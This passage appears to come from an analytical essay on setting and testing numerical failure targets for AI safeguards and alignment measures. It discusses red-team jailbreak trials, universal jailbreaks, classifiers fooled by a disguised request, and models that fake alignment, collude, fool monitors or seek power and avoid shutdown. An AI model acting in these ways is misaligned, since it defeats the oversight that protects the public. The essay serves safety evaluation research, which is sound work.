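They first use historical cases to estimate each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI. Experts then estimate how an AI of a given ability would change it. In a typical question, experts suppose that a particular coding task is the hardest one a model can solve, then estimate how likely a criminal group with that model would be to develop a particular kind of malware. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence in that range. The experts discuss their answers and revise them. A computer then repeatedly draws values from the ranges to produce a spread of possible results instead of a single figure.

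Murray and colleagues estimate an attack's chance of success by breaking it into its necessary steps and multiplying the chances of completing each one. Modest errors at each step can easily compound into a tenfold error overall. An attacker who must complete five steps, with a 40% chance at each, has about a 1% chance of success. If the true chance at each step is 63%, the overall chance is about 10%. Estimating 40% when the true figure is 63% would be an ordinary error for an expert, but five such errors in the same direction shift the required PFD by one safety integrity level.

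The factors may also change together. Murray and colleagues note that more people might try an attack when it is more likely to succeed, and that their model leaves out this effect. In the invented example, an AI that raised each attacker's chance of success from 1% to 10% might also raise the number of attackers from ten to a hundred. The developer would then face the situation in the bottom row of the table, having allowed for only one of the two changes.

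*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes SaferAI's trial of the method on cyberattacks, in which nine security experts estimated the effect of AI. One risk model can take up to a month of an expert's part-time work. As a check, Murray and colleagues gave a reviewer twelve probabilities, having secretly falsified three of them and the reasoning behind them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it was one reviewer on one occasion, and an expert who can spot a planted error may still make the same honest mistakes as his colleagues.

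Checking the estimates against reality is harder. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes calibration against known outcomes as a key unresolved challenge. It adds that groups of experts give differing estimates, so human estimates would be an uncertain benchmark for an automated method. Experts who understand both AI and the relevant kind of harm are also scarce.

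The usual way to handle poor inputs is to add a safety margin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends one for both halves of each pair, because dangerous capabilities may appear unexpectedly. But if two inputs could each be wrong by a factor of ten, a margin that covers both errors lowers a target from 0.001 to 0.00001.

Murray and colleagues describe the last stage, from estimates to a required level of mitigation, in a single sentence and without a worked example. The developer works out how the modelled scenarios relate to the wider category of risk, scales the general limit accordingly, finds the mitigation needed to stay below the scaled limit, and compares this with what the safeguards achieve. They intend the method to cover loss of control as well, but note that such scenarios have no baseline without AI. For an alignment measure, step 2 would mean estimating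 how often a model would cause a catastrophe if nobody had tried to align it, and there is no historical record on which to base that estimate.

### The misuse safety case: measuring attackers' time

The UK government's AI Security Institute worked with outside researchers on a method that relies less on a probability of failure and more on how long it takes to get past the safeguards. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) imagine a developer whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The developer must show that the assistant increases expected harm by no more than a threshold, T. T could be measured in deaths or money per year, and the paper doesn't set a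 figure.

The idea is that safeguards work by wasting an attacker's time. An attacker who has to spend weeks looking for jailbreaks may give up or run out of time before learning enough. The calculation requires seven inputs.

| Input | Where the developer gets it |
|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Judgement of experts on the threat |
| Damage from a successful attempt | Judgement of experts on the threat |
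| How long attackers are willing to keep trying | Judgement of experts on the threat |
| Chance of success after a given time with no AI | Judgement of experts on the threat |
| Chance of success after a given time with an unguarded AI | Experts, using tests of the model's dangerous capabilities |
| Dangerous requests an attacker makes per day | Experts, using tests of the model's dangerous capabilities |
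| Time needed to get past the safeguards for a given number of requests | Trials by a red team |

Only the last row measures the safeguards. A *red team*, a group the developer pays to defeat them, works through a set of dangerous requests prepared by experts. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards, and plots the requests fulfilled against the time spent. Banning testers' accounts would interrupt the trial, so the developer leaves them open and adds the delay a ban would have caused. A second team measures this delay by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

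The risk in any situation is then:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful attempt, *p(t)* is the chance of success after spending time *t*, and *f(t)* is the distribution of time attackers will spend. The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers. The developer calculates R with the safeguarded assistant and again with no assistant, and the difference must stay below T.

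Safeguards stretch *p(t)* over a longer period. In an invented example, a novice needs 90 answers and asks for three a day, which takes 30 days with an unguarded assistant. If the novice must also spend a day searching for a jailbreak for each answer, it takes 120 days, and the chance of success after 120 days is the same as it would have been after 30 days without safeguards. Attackers who lose patience in the third month give up before getting all 90 answers.

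Clymer and colleagues do not calculate a PFD, but their model gives a rough equivalent: the extra risk with safeguards divided by the extra risk without them. If an unguarded assistant raised the number of attacks from 0.02 to 0.1 a year and a guarded one raised it only to 0.0201, the ratio would be 0.00125, the figure the invented example requires. This ratio has an advantage over a count of blocked requests because it depends on whether attackers still succeed. A filter that misses half of all requests might do well on it if attackers could not succeed without the half it blocks.

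The method also accounts for safeguards that become less effective. The red team keeps working after release, and the developer promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within a month of a forecast that the risk will cross T. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, which gets the model to answer any question. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross T because attackers still needed time to use what they learned. They chose the one-month deadline arbitrarily, and it would be far too long for a harm that somebody could cause in a few days.

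How reassuring the delay is depends on the threshold. In the invented example, there would be 0.1 attacks a year without safeguards. If that rate applied in full for one month, the expected number of attacks would be about 0.008, which is as much as the tolerance allows in 83 years. A developer with a limit this strict would need almost every attacker to be too slow to benefit from the lapse.

Clymer and colleagues say that some of the model's assumptions are false, although a developer can choose inputs that err on the safe side. For instance, the model assumes that the number of attempts is fixed, that each attempt is independent, and that an AI affects risk only through the time an attack takes. They call the model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but still think it is better than no model. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the AI Security Institute presents the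 safety case as one path among several and expects some developers to need stricter thresholds.

Both methods let a developer reason from harm to safeguards, but neither produces a number that a regulator could adopt. SaferAI's method relies on expert estimates throughout. The safety case replaces one important estimate with a measurement but leaves six others to judgement.

### Sharing the target among layers

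A developer may be unable to build a single safeguard that fails only once in a thousand attacks, but could try to meet that target with three weaker ones. Suppose that refusal training, a filter and account bans each fail to stop one attack in ten. If an attack succeeds only when all three fail, and the failures are independent, the probability that it succeeds is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, which meets the target.

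Independence means that a failure in one layer makes a failure in the others no more likely. A *common-cause failure* breaks this condition, because one cause defeats several layers at once. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, separates the chance that a shared cause defeats both of two barriers from the chance that each fails for its own reasons. With a third layer added, the sum is:

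P = q_cc + (1 − q_cc) × q₁ × q₂ × q₃

The first term, q_cc, is the probability of the shared cause, and the other three are the layers' separate chances of failing when the shared cause is absent. Suppose that each layer fails one time in ten and that the shared cause accounts for 10% of those failures. Then q_cc is 0.01. The chance that all three layers fail separately adds less than 0.001. The total probability that all three fail is therefore about 0.011, eleven times the target, and almost all of it comes from the shared cause.

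More layers of the same kind would hardly help. A fourth layer with the same weakness lowers the probability that all the layers fail from about 0.0107 to about 0.0101, and adding more layers never brings it below 0.01. To meet the target with four layers, the developer would have to keep shared causes below about 1% of each layer's failures. With three layers that each fail one time in ten, the developer could meet the target only if the layers had no shared causes of failure.

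The safeguards in the misuse safety case may not be independent. Clymer and colleagues' imaginary developer uses one classifier to check each request and another to check the request together with the reply. It also bans users who repeatedly make suspicious requests and repairs weaknesses, including those the second classifier identifies. A jailbreak that makes a dangerous request look innocent to both classifiers could therefore also leave the account open and the weakness unrepaired. The developer might then count four layers of protection when such an attacker has to get past only one. This is a good reason for the red team to attack most of the safeguards together, as it does in the safety case, because testing them together captures shared failures without anyone having to estimate them.

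Software engineers have tested the independence assumption directly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who had programmers write separate versions of a program from the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 versions written by AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages, and again found substantial shared failure. Neither experiment tested safeguards against misuse, but a developer who builds a model and its filters from similar data should not assume that they fail independently, and anyone who multiplies their failure rates should have to show that they do.

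Designers of physical barriers reduce shared failures by making each barrier use a different technology, draw on a different power source or measure a different quantity. The nearest equivalent for misuse might be a safeguard that does not read the request, such as an identity check before a user gets access to advanced biology. A stolen identity would defeat that check but would not help the attacker fool a filter.

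### Do alignment techniques fail together?

A more basic problem with adding up layers of alignment measures is that several of the standard techniques resemble one another, so they may fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate this with ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the techniques fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, it is one in ten, the same as for a single technique.

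Dung and Mai took seven techniques and asked which of seven general conditions might defeat each one. The conditions include:

- sudden jumps in ability
- models that learn early in training to fake good behaviour
- AIs that collude with one another
- tasks that are as hard to check as to do
- lessons from training that carry over to new situations in dangerous ways

Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into companies' existing training. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. In a variant, another AI gives the ratings, guided by written principles. In *weak-to-strong generalisation*, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor. Dung and Mai judge that human feedback is vulnerable to five of the seven conditions, and that the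 other two techniques are vulnerable to the same five and also to collusion.

As an invented example, if each of the three techniques failed 10% of the time and a shared cause were behind 90% of the failures, all three would fail together about 9% of the time, barely better than the 10% for one technique alone.

Combining *debate* with *representation engineering* looks better. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, which might expose a deceptive model but would fail if the two colluded. In representation engineering, researchers identify patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and then alter them. This technique does not depend on AIs checking each other, but a model that learned deception early might fool it. Dung and Mai think the pair would cover almost all the conditions, if developers can make debate work in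 practice and the two techniques prove compatible. In their table, dangerous carry-over from training still threatens both, as it does every other technique listed except *Scientist AI*, a proposed system that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals.

Dung and Mai based these judgements on reasoning and earlier research, not experiments, and they call the analysis highly exploratory. Their table and text are also inconsistent in places. For example, the table lists no weakness to deception or collusion for *iterated amplification*, in which a person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, but they warn of both in the text.

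More importantly for a numerical target, the analysis identifies shared vulnerabilities but does not estimate how often they cause failures. Two techniques might both be vulnerable to deception, but one might fail in half of the cases where it occurs and the other in one in a hundred. The analysis therefore cannot supply the common-cause share that the formula needs, though it does give good reason to reject a calculation that sets this share at zero for the three cheap techniques. Dung and Mai did not include monitoring and other controls on finished models in their comparison, but they suggest that these are promising extra layers because they work differently.

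*Safety Cases* (2024) proposes a way to argue about such layers without a figure for the shared cause. In the system it considers, a catastrophe can happen only if an AI agent and all the models watching it misbehave. The developer first monitors how often each one misbehaves independently and shows that these lapses are unlikely to coincide. The developer then lists the ways they could fail together, for example by coordinating, or because the agent finds one trick that fools all the models watching it, and argues that each is unlikely. This second step covers only the causes on the list, so the calculated risk leaves out any cause that nobody thought of, which may account for most of the real risk.

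### Per attack, per request, per decision or per hour

Even a correct PFD can mislead if it is applied to the wrong unit. The 0.001 in the invented example is a probability per attacker, while developers usually test their filters on single requests. Suppose each attacker makes 50 dangerous requests and the filter's failures are independent. If the attacker needs only one useful answer, the filter can fail on no more than about one request in 50,000 and still meet the target. If the attacker needs all 50 answers and cannot retry blocked requests, the filter can fail on 87% of requests. The per-request failure rate that meets the target therefore depends heavily on how the attack works.

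The problem is worse for an AI that acts continuously. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) applies a failure rate of one in a billion per decision, which sounds like aviation's standard for catastrophic failures, to an AI that makes 1,000 decisions a second. The AI makes a billion decisions in a million seconds, so it fails about once every 11.6 days, or 31 times a year. Yao counts every such failure as a catastrophe. That would be far too pessimistic for most systems, since many bad decisions do little damage or leave time to correct them, but converting the rate per decision into a rate per year is sound for any failure that a target is meant to limit.

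Aviation's ceiling of one failure in a billion applies per flight hour. The AI makes 3.6 million decisions an hour, so a ceiling of one failure in a billion decisions is 3.6 million times more lenient. To match aviation's ceiling, the AI could fail only once in 3.6 million billion decisions.

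## How much testing would show that a target is met?

A developer whose filter is allowed to fail on at most one dangerous request in a thousand can test it by sending dangerous requests and counting the failures. If the filter blocks the first 1,000, that is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a filter with a failure rate of exactly one in a thousand would block 1,000 in a row 37% of the time.

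The test has to be long enough that a filter worse than the target would almost certainly fail at least once. If the filter fails with probability p on each request, and the requests are independent, the chance of no failures in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Allowing a 5% chance of being fooled gives:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability p is about 3/n. The bound is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, that of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, so np is about 3.

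| Target | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 per demand | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 per demand | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 per demand, the strict end of SIL 4 | 300,000 | 470,000 |
| 1 in a billion per hour, aviation's ceiling for catastrophic failures | 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years | 4.7 billion hours, or about 541,000 years |
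| 1 in 100 million per year, Russell's limit | 300 million system-years | 470 million system-years |

A system-year is one system running for one year. The 95% means that a filter which misses the target would pass the test at most 5% of the time, not that a filter which passes has a 95% chance of meeting the target. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The rule assumes that the test requests resemble those the filter will face in use, which is doubtful when attackers adapt. It also assumes that the test results are independent of one another. Suppose the 3,000 requests are 30 jailbreaks, each reworded a hundred times, and all the rewordings of a jailbreak work or fail together. The developer then has only 30 independent trials, and the bound is one in ten.

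A single failure raises the multiplier from 3 to about 4.7, but the developer has to fix the number of trials in advance. If it plans 3,000 trials but extends the test to 4,700 whenever it sees one failure, and passes the filter if there are no more, a filter with a true failure rate of one in a thousand will pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

Good filters can also fail the test. A filter that fails on average once in 10,000 requests, a tenth of the target rate, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000. To have a 95% chance of no failures, a filter would have to fail only about once in 58,000 requests.

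### Two papers from 1993

Software engineers faced these numbers when computers began flying aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA considered a program that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They chose an easy case, in which the program is equally likely to fail on every input. Its mean time to failure would have to be ten billion hours, so one copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

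A test that stops at the first failure is poor at detecting unreliable systems. Butler and Finelli calculated that if such a test wrongly rejects only 5% of systems that meet the target, it accepts more than half of those that fail ten times as often as the target allows. Continuing until the third failure reduces that share to 1 or 2% but triples the testing time.

One shortcut they considered is a *reliability growth model*, which predicts a program's future reliability from how fast it has improved as programmers removed its bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation requirement after 23 repairs. But the 23rd bug would be so rare that testers would wait an average of 340,000 years for it to appear.

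Another shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and combine their outputs by majority vote. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two versions fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they aren't, the true rate might be once in ten million hours, a thousand times worse, and a century of testing would probably not reveal the difference. Knight and Leveson could reject independence because their programs failed often enough for joint failures to show up in testing. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can never confirm independence for very reliable systems, though they can refute it.

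This applies to layered safeguards. A developer might test three layers on 3,000 attacks each, show that each layer fails at most once in a thousand attacks, and multiply the rates to claim that all three fail together at most once in a billion. Testing the combined rate directly would take 3 billion attacks.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but that engineers can test quickly. A program that receives one input a month, and that engineers can test at a tenth of a second per input, would need only 16 days of testing to show that it meets their aviation requirement. They did not think this helped with aircraft, whose computers handle ten or more inputs a second, but it is useful for misuse safeguards. A nerve-agent filter that faces ten thousand dangerous requests a year would have to miss fewer than about one in 114,000 to reach SIL 1 in the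 per-hour column. Showing this with real requests alone would take 34 years. Test requests sent at one a second would take four days, if somebody could grade the answers as quickly.

They called failure rates above one in a thousand per hour "low reliability", rates from there down to one in ten million "moderate", and lower rates "ultrareliability". They thought experiments could settle questions about only the first two bands. Even that is optimistic, because they also said budgets rarely allow testing more than ten copies at once, and showing a rate of one in ten million per hour with ten copies would take about 340 years.

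Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a person should believe after a successful test. They assumed that the program fails at a constant but unknown rate and that the test resembles real use. For an observer who begins with no view about the rate, after t₀ hours without a failure:

chance of surviving another t hours = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

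A program that has run for a thousand hours without failure has an even chance of running for another thousand, so showing an even chance of a billion hours without failure would take a billion hours of failure-free testing.

An observer who already has a favourable opinion of the program could need less testing, but Littlewood and Strigini showed how strong that opinion has to be. In their example, someone watches a program run for a thousand hours without failure and then gives it an even chance of lasting a million. That person must have put the chance at about 46% before the test began, so the test raised their estimate by about four percentage points.

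They were no more hopeful about removing faults one by one. Testing a military command system brought steadily smaller gains in reliability. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The gains shrank because testers found the frequent faults early and the rare ones remained. Each repair may also introduce a new fault, so the developer needs another long run without failures before trusting the repaired program. An AI developer that retrains a model after every successful jailbreak has the same problem, because its earlier trials tested a different model.

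A track record of good products does not supply the missing evidence either. If a method has succeeded in all n of its past uses, and nobody had a prior view of how good it was, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). If each model counts as one use of an alignment measure, a company that had trained ten well-behaved models would face a one-in-12 chance that the eleventh would misbehave. To reduce that chance to one in a thousand, it would need 998 successes in a row and would have to be sure that each was a success.

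The lowest failure probability that testing can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing somebody will pay for. Faster computers have moved this limit by making huge simulated tests affordable, but the results can then be doubted if the simulation is in doubt, or the *test oracle*, the procedure that decides whether each output was correct. Later writers often attributed a fixed limit to Littlewood and Strigini, who had cited guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which safety engineers could never assume a PFD better than one in 10,000 for critical software. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that they had set no such limit themselves.

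Targets had also become stricter. The protection system for a proposed British reactor needed a probability of failure on demand (PFD) no worse than one in a billion, a hundredth of the figure for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years earlier. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing to validate the software of SIL 4 systems, but also recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

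### What prior evidence can buy

A developer testing a safeguard already knows how it works and how similar safeguards have performed. A *Bayesian* calculation combines this prior knowledge with the test results, but it needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and no engineer has beliefs that detailed. If the engineer uses a convenient curve to supply these probabilities, the curve's shape can determine the result when the test produces few or no failures.

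*Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids this by asking for much less. The assessor makes one defensible statement, such as "I am 90% sure that this filter fails on no more than one request in 100,000". Infinitely many curves fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable result. When the test produces no failures, the worst case puts 90% of the belief at exactly one in 100,000 and the other 10% only just beyond the target. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, derived a formula that in this case becomes:

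confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Here θ is the prior confidence, ε is the failure rate it refers to, p is the target, and n is the number of trials. For the filter, ε is one in 100,000 and p is one in 1,000.

| Prior confidence that the filter fails at most once in 100,000 | Trials without failure for 95% confidence in 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,200 |
| 50% | 3,000 |
| 90% | 750 |
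| 95% | None |

The bottom row shows a weakness of any such argument, which is that the number of trials needed depends on how confident the assessor already is. A developer who is already 95% sure needs no test, and a sceptic who is 10% sure needs seven times as many trials as a colleague who is 90% sure. Assessors can therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the filter is good enough. The method also gives no confidence in a failure rate below one in 100,000, however many trials succeed, because the assessor stated a prior only for that figure.

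Zhao and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013, so by the 3/n rule, a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is as safe. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver needs 69 million miles, while one who is 10% sure needs 476 million.

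They justify the 90% by supposing that the car has a simple backup system that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. An AI developer might make a comparable case for an identity check or a fixed limit on the computers a model can reach. The case would be much harder to make for refusal training, because nobody can check a model's learned behaviour against a design.

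A single failure can erase the benefit of a strong prior. For a somewhat stricter target of about one death in 243 million miles, the same 90% assessor would need about 190 million miles with no deaths. After one death, Zhao and colleagues estimate that the assessor would need 3.9 billion miles, about 20 times as many and over three times what a neutral prior would require. A near-perfect car would almost never kill anyone, so one death is strong evidence that the car is not near perfect.

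Changing the system can also require more testing. Suppose the car completes its 69 million miles and the company then updates the software. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the car needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs 19 million more miles, and if 80% sure, it needs 170 million, more than the original test. AI companies replace their models every few months, and any claim that relies on old test results depends on how sure someone is that the new model is no worse.

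Researchers have continued to relax the assumptions. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, do not require test results to be strictly independent, and add another unknown to their model, the probability that one failure is followed by another. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company releases vehicles in stages and safe operation at each stage supports a stronger prediction for the next. A staged release of an AI model could work in the same way for harms that society can survive and learn from, but it offers no such protection if the first failure is the catastrophe.

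### Are image datasets ever large enough?

Goldman and Tsotsos argue that no set of test images, however large, can show that an image classifier meets a safety target. They estimate that a camera with a resolution of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels could take at least 10⁴⁰⁰ different photographs. Even if only 10²⁰ images were relevant, a test set of a billion would cover one in 100 billion of them.

The number of possible images matters less than that comparison suggests, because the 3/n rule doesn't depend on the size of the population. Testing 3,000 images drawn at random is an equally good test of a one-in-a-thousand target whether there are a million possible images or 10⁴⁰⁰.

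Goldman and Tsotsos's stronger argument is that nobody draws the images at random. Dataset builders choose categories, decide how many pictures each needs, and fill them from search engines or their own cameras. Survey researchers call this *quota sampling*, and studies of surveys have found that its results differ from those of good random samples. Adding more images reduces random error but not the error from biased selection. As evidence, Goldman and Tsotsos cite classifiers that did much worse on new test sets, even though researchers had built these by the same process as the originals.

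Goldman and Tsotsos allow for exceptions. If a hospital's X-rays change little from year to year, all the X-rays it takes in one year would serve as a random sample for that hospital. An AI company could likewise draw a random sample of its users' requests, which would support a claim about those users for as long as they kept behaving the same way. Goldman and Tsotsos would rather examine how a model reaches its decisions than measure its accuracy, but they do not show how this would produce a failure probability.

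### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

The 3/n rule uses only whether each trial failed. Tests of a language model can provide more information, because its answers vary at random, and a request it almost always refuses may still have a small, measurable chance of succeeding. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used these chances in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) to predict failures too rare to appear in their test sample.

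The researchers first estimate, for each request in the sample, the probability that the model will give a harmful answer. They take the ten highest probabilities, transform them to a scale on which the highest values should fall along a straight line, and fit that line. Extending the line gives an estimate of the highest probability in a much larger set of requests. For example, they might use a sample of 1,000 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000.

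For the main test, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with what happened in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They also predicted the chance of at least one harmful answer in up to 500,000 requests. Most of these experiments measured the probability of a fixed harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little computation. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers. In another experiment, they gave a model 100,000 different sets of background instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions that offered a chance to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere.

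| What they forecast | Average error, as a multiple |
|---|---|
| Worst request, fixed harmful sentence or keyword | 50 |
| Share of requests that often produce a harmful keyword | 6 to 7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer in a large set, from 1,000 requests | 20 |
| Worst request, whole answers sampled | 1.5 |
| Worst instructions for multiple-choice misbehaviour, when none in the sample had produced it | 1.5 |
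| Share of instructions that produce such misbehaviour | 11 |

The errors of 1.5 come from experiments in which the probabilities were already fairly large, so there was less room for a large error. For the fixed sentences and keywords, 72% of the forecasts of the worst request were within a factor of ten of the true value. If the average error of 50 is for the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

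A regulator would worry most about forecasts that are too low. Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts underestimated the worst request 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. A 34% rate is good for a forecast but too high for a safety guarantee, since a 95% upper bound should be too low at most 5% of the time. A developer could multiply the forecast by a safety margin, but a margin large enough to cover underestimates by factors in the thousands would cancel most of the method's benefit.

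The longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many requests as the sample. Jones and colleagues think the line would extend to billions of requests, but they did not test this because it would cost too much. They also drew the sample and the larger set from the same source, and their simulated attackers did not adapt.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) aims to estimate much smaller probabilities using *importance sampling*, which makes failures more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain request once in 10,000 tries. Researchers alter its internal activity to create an unsafe version that does so once in ten. In 500 samples, the unsafe version produces about 50 harmful answers. Each is about a thousand times less likely to come from the real model, so the researchers count it as a thousandth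 of a failure. That makes about 0.05 failures in 500 samples, or one in 10,000. According to the paper, 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of this size, whereas the 3/n rule would need 30,000. But the estimate is for a single request, and a target for a filter covers all the requests it might receive.

The correction can also fail by making the model look safer than it is. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that estimates become unstable or collapse when the unsafe version rarely produces a type of failure that the real model produces. In the example, the real model might have two ways of giving the harmful answer, while the unsafe version makes only one of them more common. The researchers would then probably see only that one and report a figure that was too low, and nothing in the results would reveal the error.

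*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. It breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps. If the model has a one-in-ten chance of getting from each step to the next, its chance of getting through nine steps is one in a billion, and researchers can estimate the chance at each step with a modest sample. The paper reports that an earlier method, which searched for inputs that trigger the event, often found none for the rarest events and so estimated their probability as zero. A regulator could mistake that estimate for proof of safety.

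Here, one in a billion is the probability that a model produces a particular output when its inputs come from a specified source. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) argues that any such probability needs an explicit, reproducible distribution of prompts. Automated red teams, by contrast, keep shifting towards prompts that make the model fail, so their success rate does not estimate how often it fails in ordinary use.

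### Confidence in the whole argument

Test results are only part of a safety case. The developer also has to argue that the testers were skilled enough, that the grading was right and that the list of threats was complete. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* tried to attach a probability to one such argument, that an AI system cannot make cyberattacks worse.

The researchers considered a fragment with seven parts, all of which had to be true. To be 95% confident in the fragment, they needed 99.3% confidence in each part, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. They doubted that anyone could justify such confidence in judgements about the future. A complete case has many more parts. If it had 70, the same overall confidence would require about 99.93% confidence in each.

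These figures assume the parts are independent and that the argument fails if any one part fails. The researchers note that several lines of argument for the same claim might ease the requirement. To make the individual judgements less subjective, they had language models play a panel of experts who give estimates and then revise them. They present this method as reproducible and more open to inspection than a human panel, but the simulated panel can also repeat the same mistake every time.

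Even 95% confidence in a safety case is low when the target is very small. Suppose a safety case concludes that a safeguard meets a target of at most one failure in 10,000 attacks, and a regulator is 95% confident in the argument. If the argument is wrong, the safeguard could fail every time, so the overall probability of failure could be about 5%, almost all of it from doubt about the argument. Even if the regulator were sure that a flawed safeguard would fail at most one time in ten, the probability would still be about 0.5%, or 50 times the target. More trials would help only if they reduced the doubt about the argument.

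### What testing could reach today

If the trials were representative, a developer could run enough of them to test a misuse filter against any of the four safety integrity levels in the per-demand column. Showing that a filter meets the strictest figure, one failure in 100,000 requests, takes 300,000 requests without a failure. Jones and colleagues generated 1.9 million requests for their experiments on dangerous substances.

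Grading the answers could be a problem. In a test of 300,000 answers, a grader that raises a false alarm once in a thousand answers would produce about 300 false alarms, which people could check by hand. If the grader detects only half of the harmful answers, the developer needs twice as many trials. If it always misses a certain kind of harmful answer, no number of trials will reveal the problem.

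Per-attacker targets take far more work to test, because each trial is a whole campaign. The imaginary developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case counts only attempts that last more than two weeks. At two weeks each, 3,000 campaigns would take about 115 years of one person's work. A large company could pay for that once, but hardly for every new model. Testing a target of one in 10,000 would take more than a thousand person-years. Automated attackers would be cheaper, but the developer would have to show that they are as good as human ones.

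Testing against aviation's target of one in a billion per hour is less impractical for AI than it was for aircraft, because a company can run many copies of a model. A million copies would accumulate 3 billion hours in 125 days. But the copies share the same weaknesses and run during the same 125 days. They might handle a great variety of tasks, which would provide good evidence about failures triggered by unusual tasks, but almost none about failures that depend on an event that has not happened yet, such as the outbreak of a war or the arrival of a more capable rival model. Butler and Finelli wanted copies to shorten the wait, but copies do that only if each one gives the failure a separate chance to happen.

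Testing cannot show that alignment measures meet a per-model failure target. Showing that at most one model in a thousand fails would require testing 3,000 separately trained models and finding all of them well behaved, but companies train only a handful each year, often by similar methods.

Showing that Russell's limit is met would take even longer. If the limit applies to each company, eight companies would have to operate for 37.5 million years without losing control to accumulate 300 million system-years. If it applies to the whole industry, there is only one industry to observe, so it would take 300 million years.

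## Does a failure probability make sense against attackers, or for a model that may know it is being tested?

Every probability of failure on demand (PFD), and so every safety integrity level (SIL), assumes that demands arrive independently of the safeguard's weaknesses. In a chemical plant, for example, the reactor may overheat and the shut-down valve may stick, but neither causes the other. A PFD also assumes that demands keep coming from the same distribution, because otherwise past failures would be no guide to future ones.

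Suppose the valve sticks once every ten years on average, and an engineer checks it every year and frees it if necessary. It stays stuck for about six months each time, so it is out of action 5% of the time. If the reactor overheats at random moments, the valve fails on 5% of those occasions, and its PFD is 0.05. A saboteur who knew when the valve was stuck, and who could make the reactor overheat, would wait until it stuck and succeed every time. The PFD of 0.05 therefore applies only to accidental overheating.

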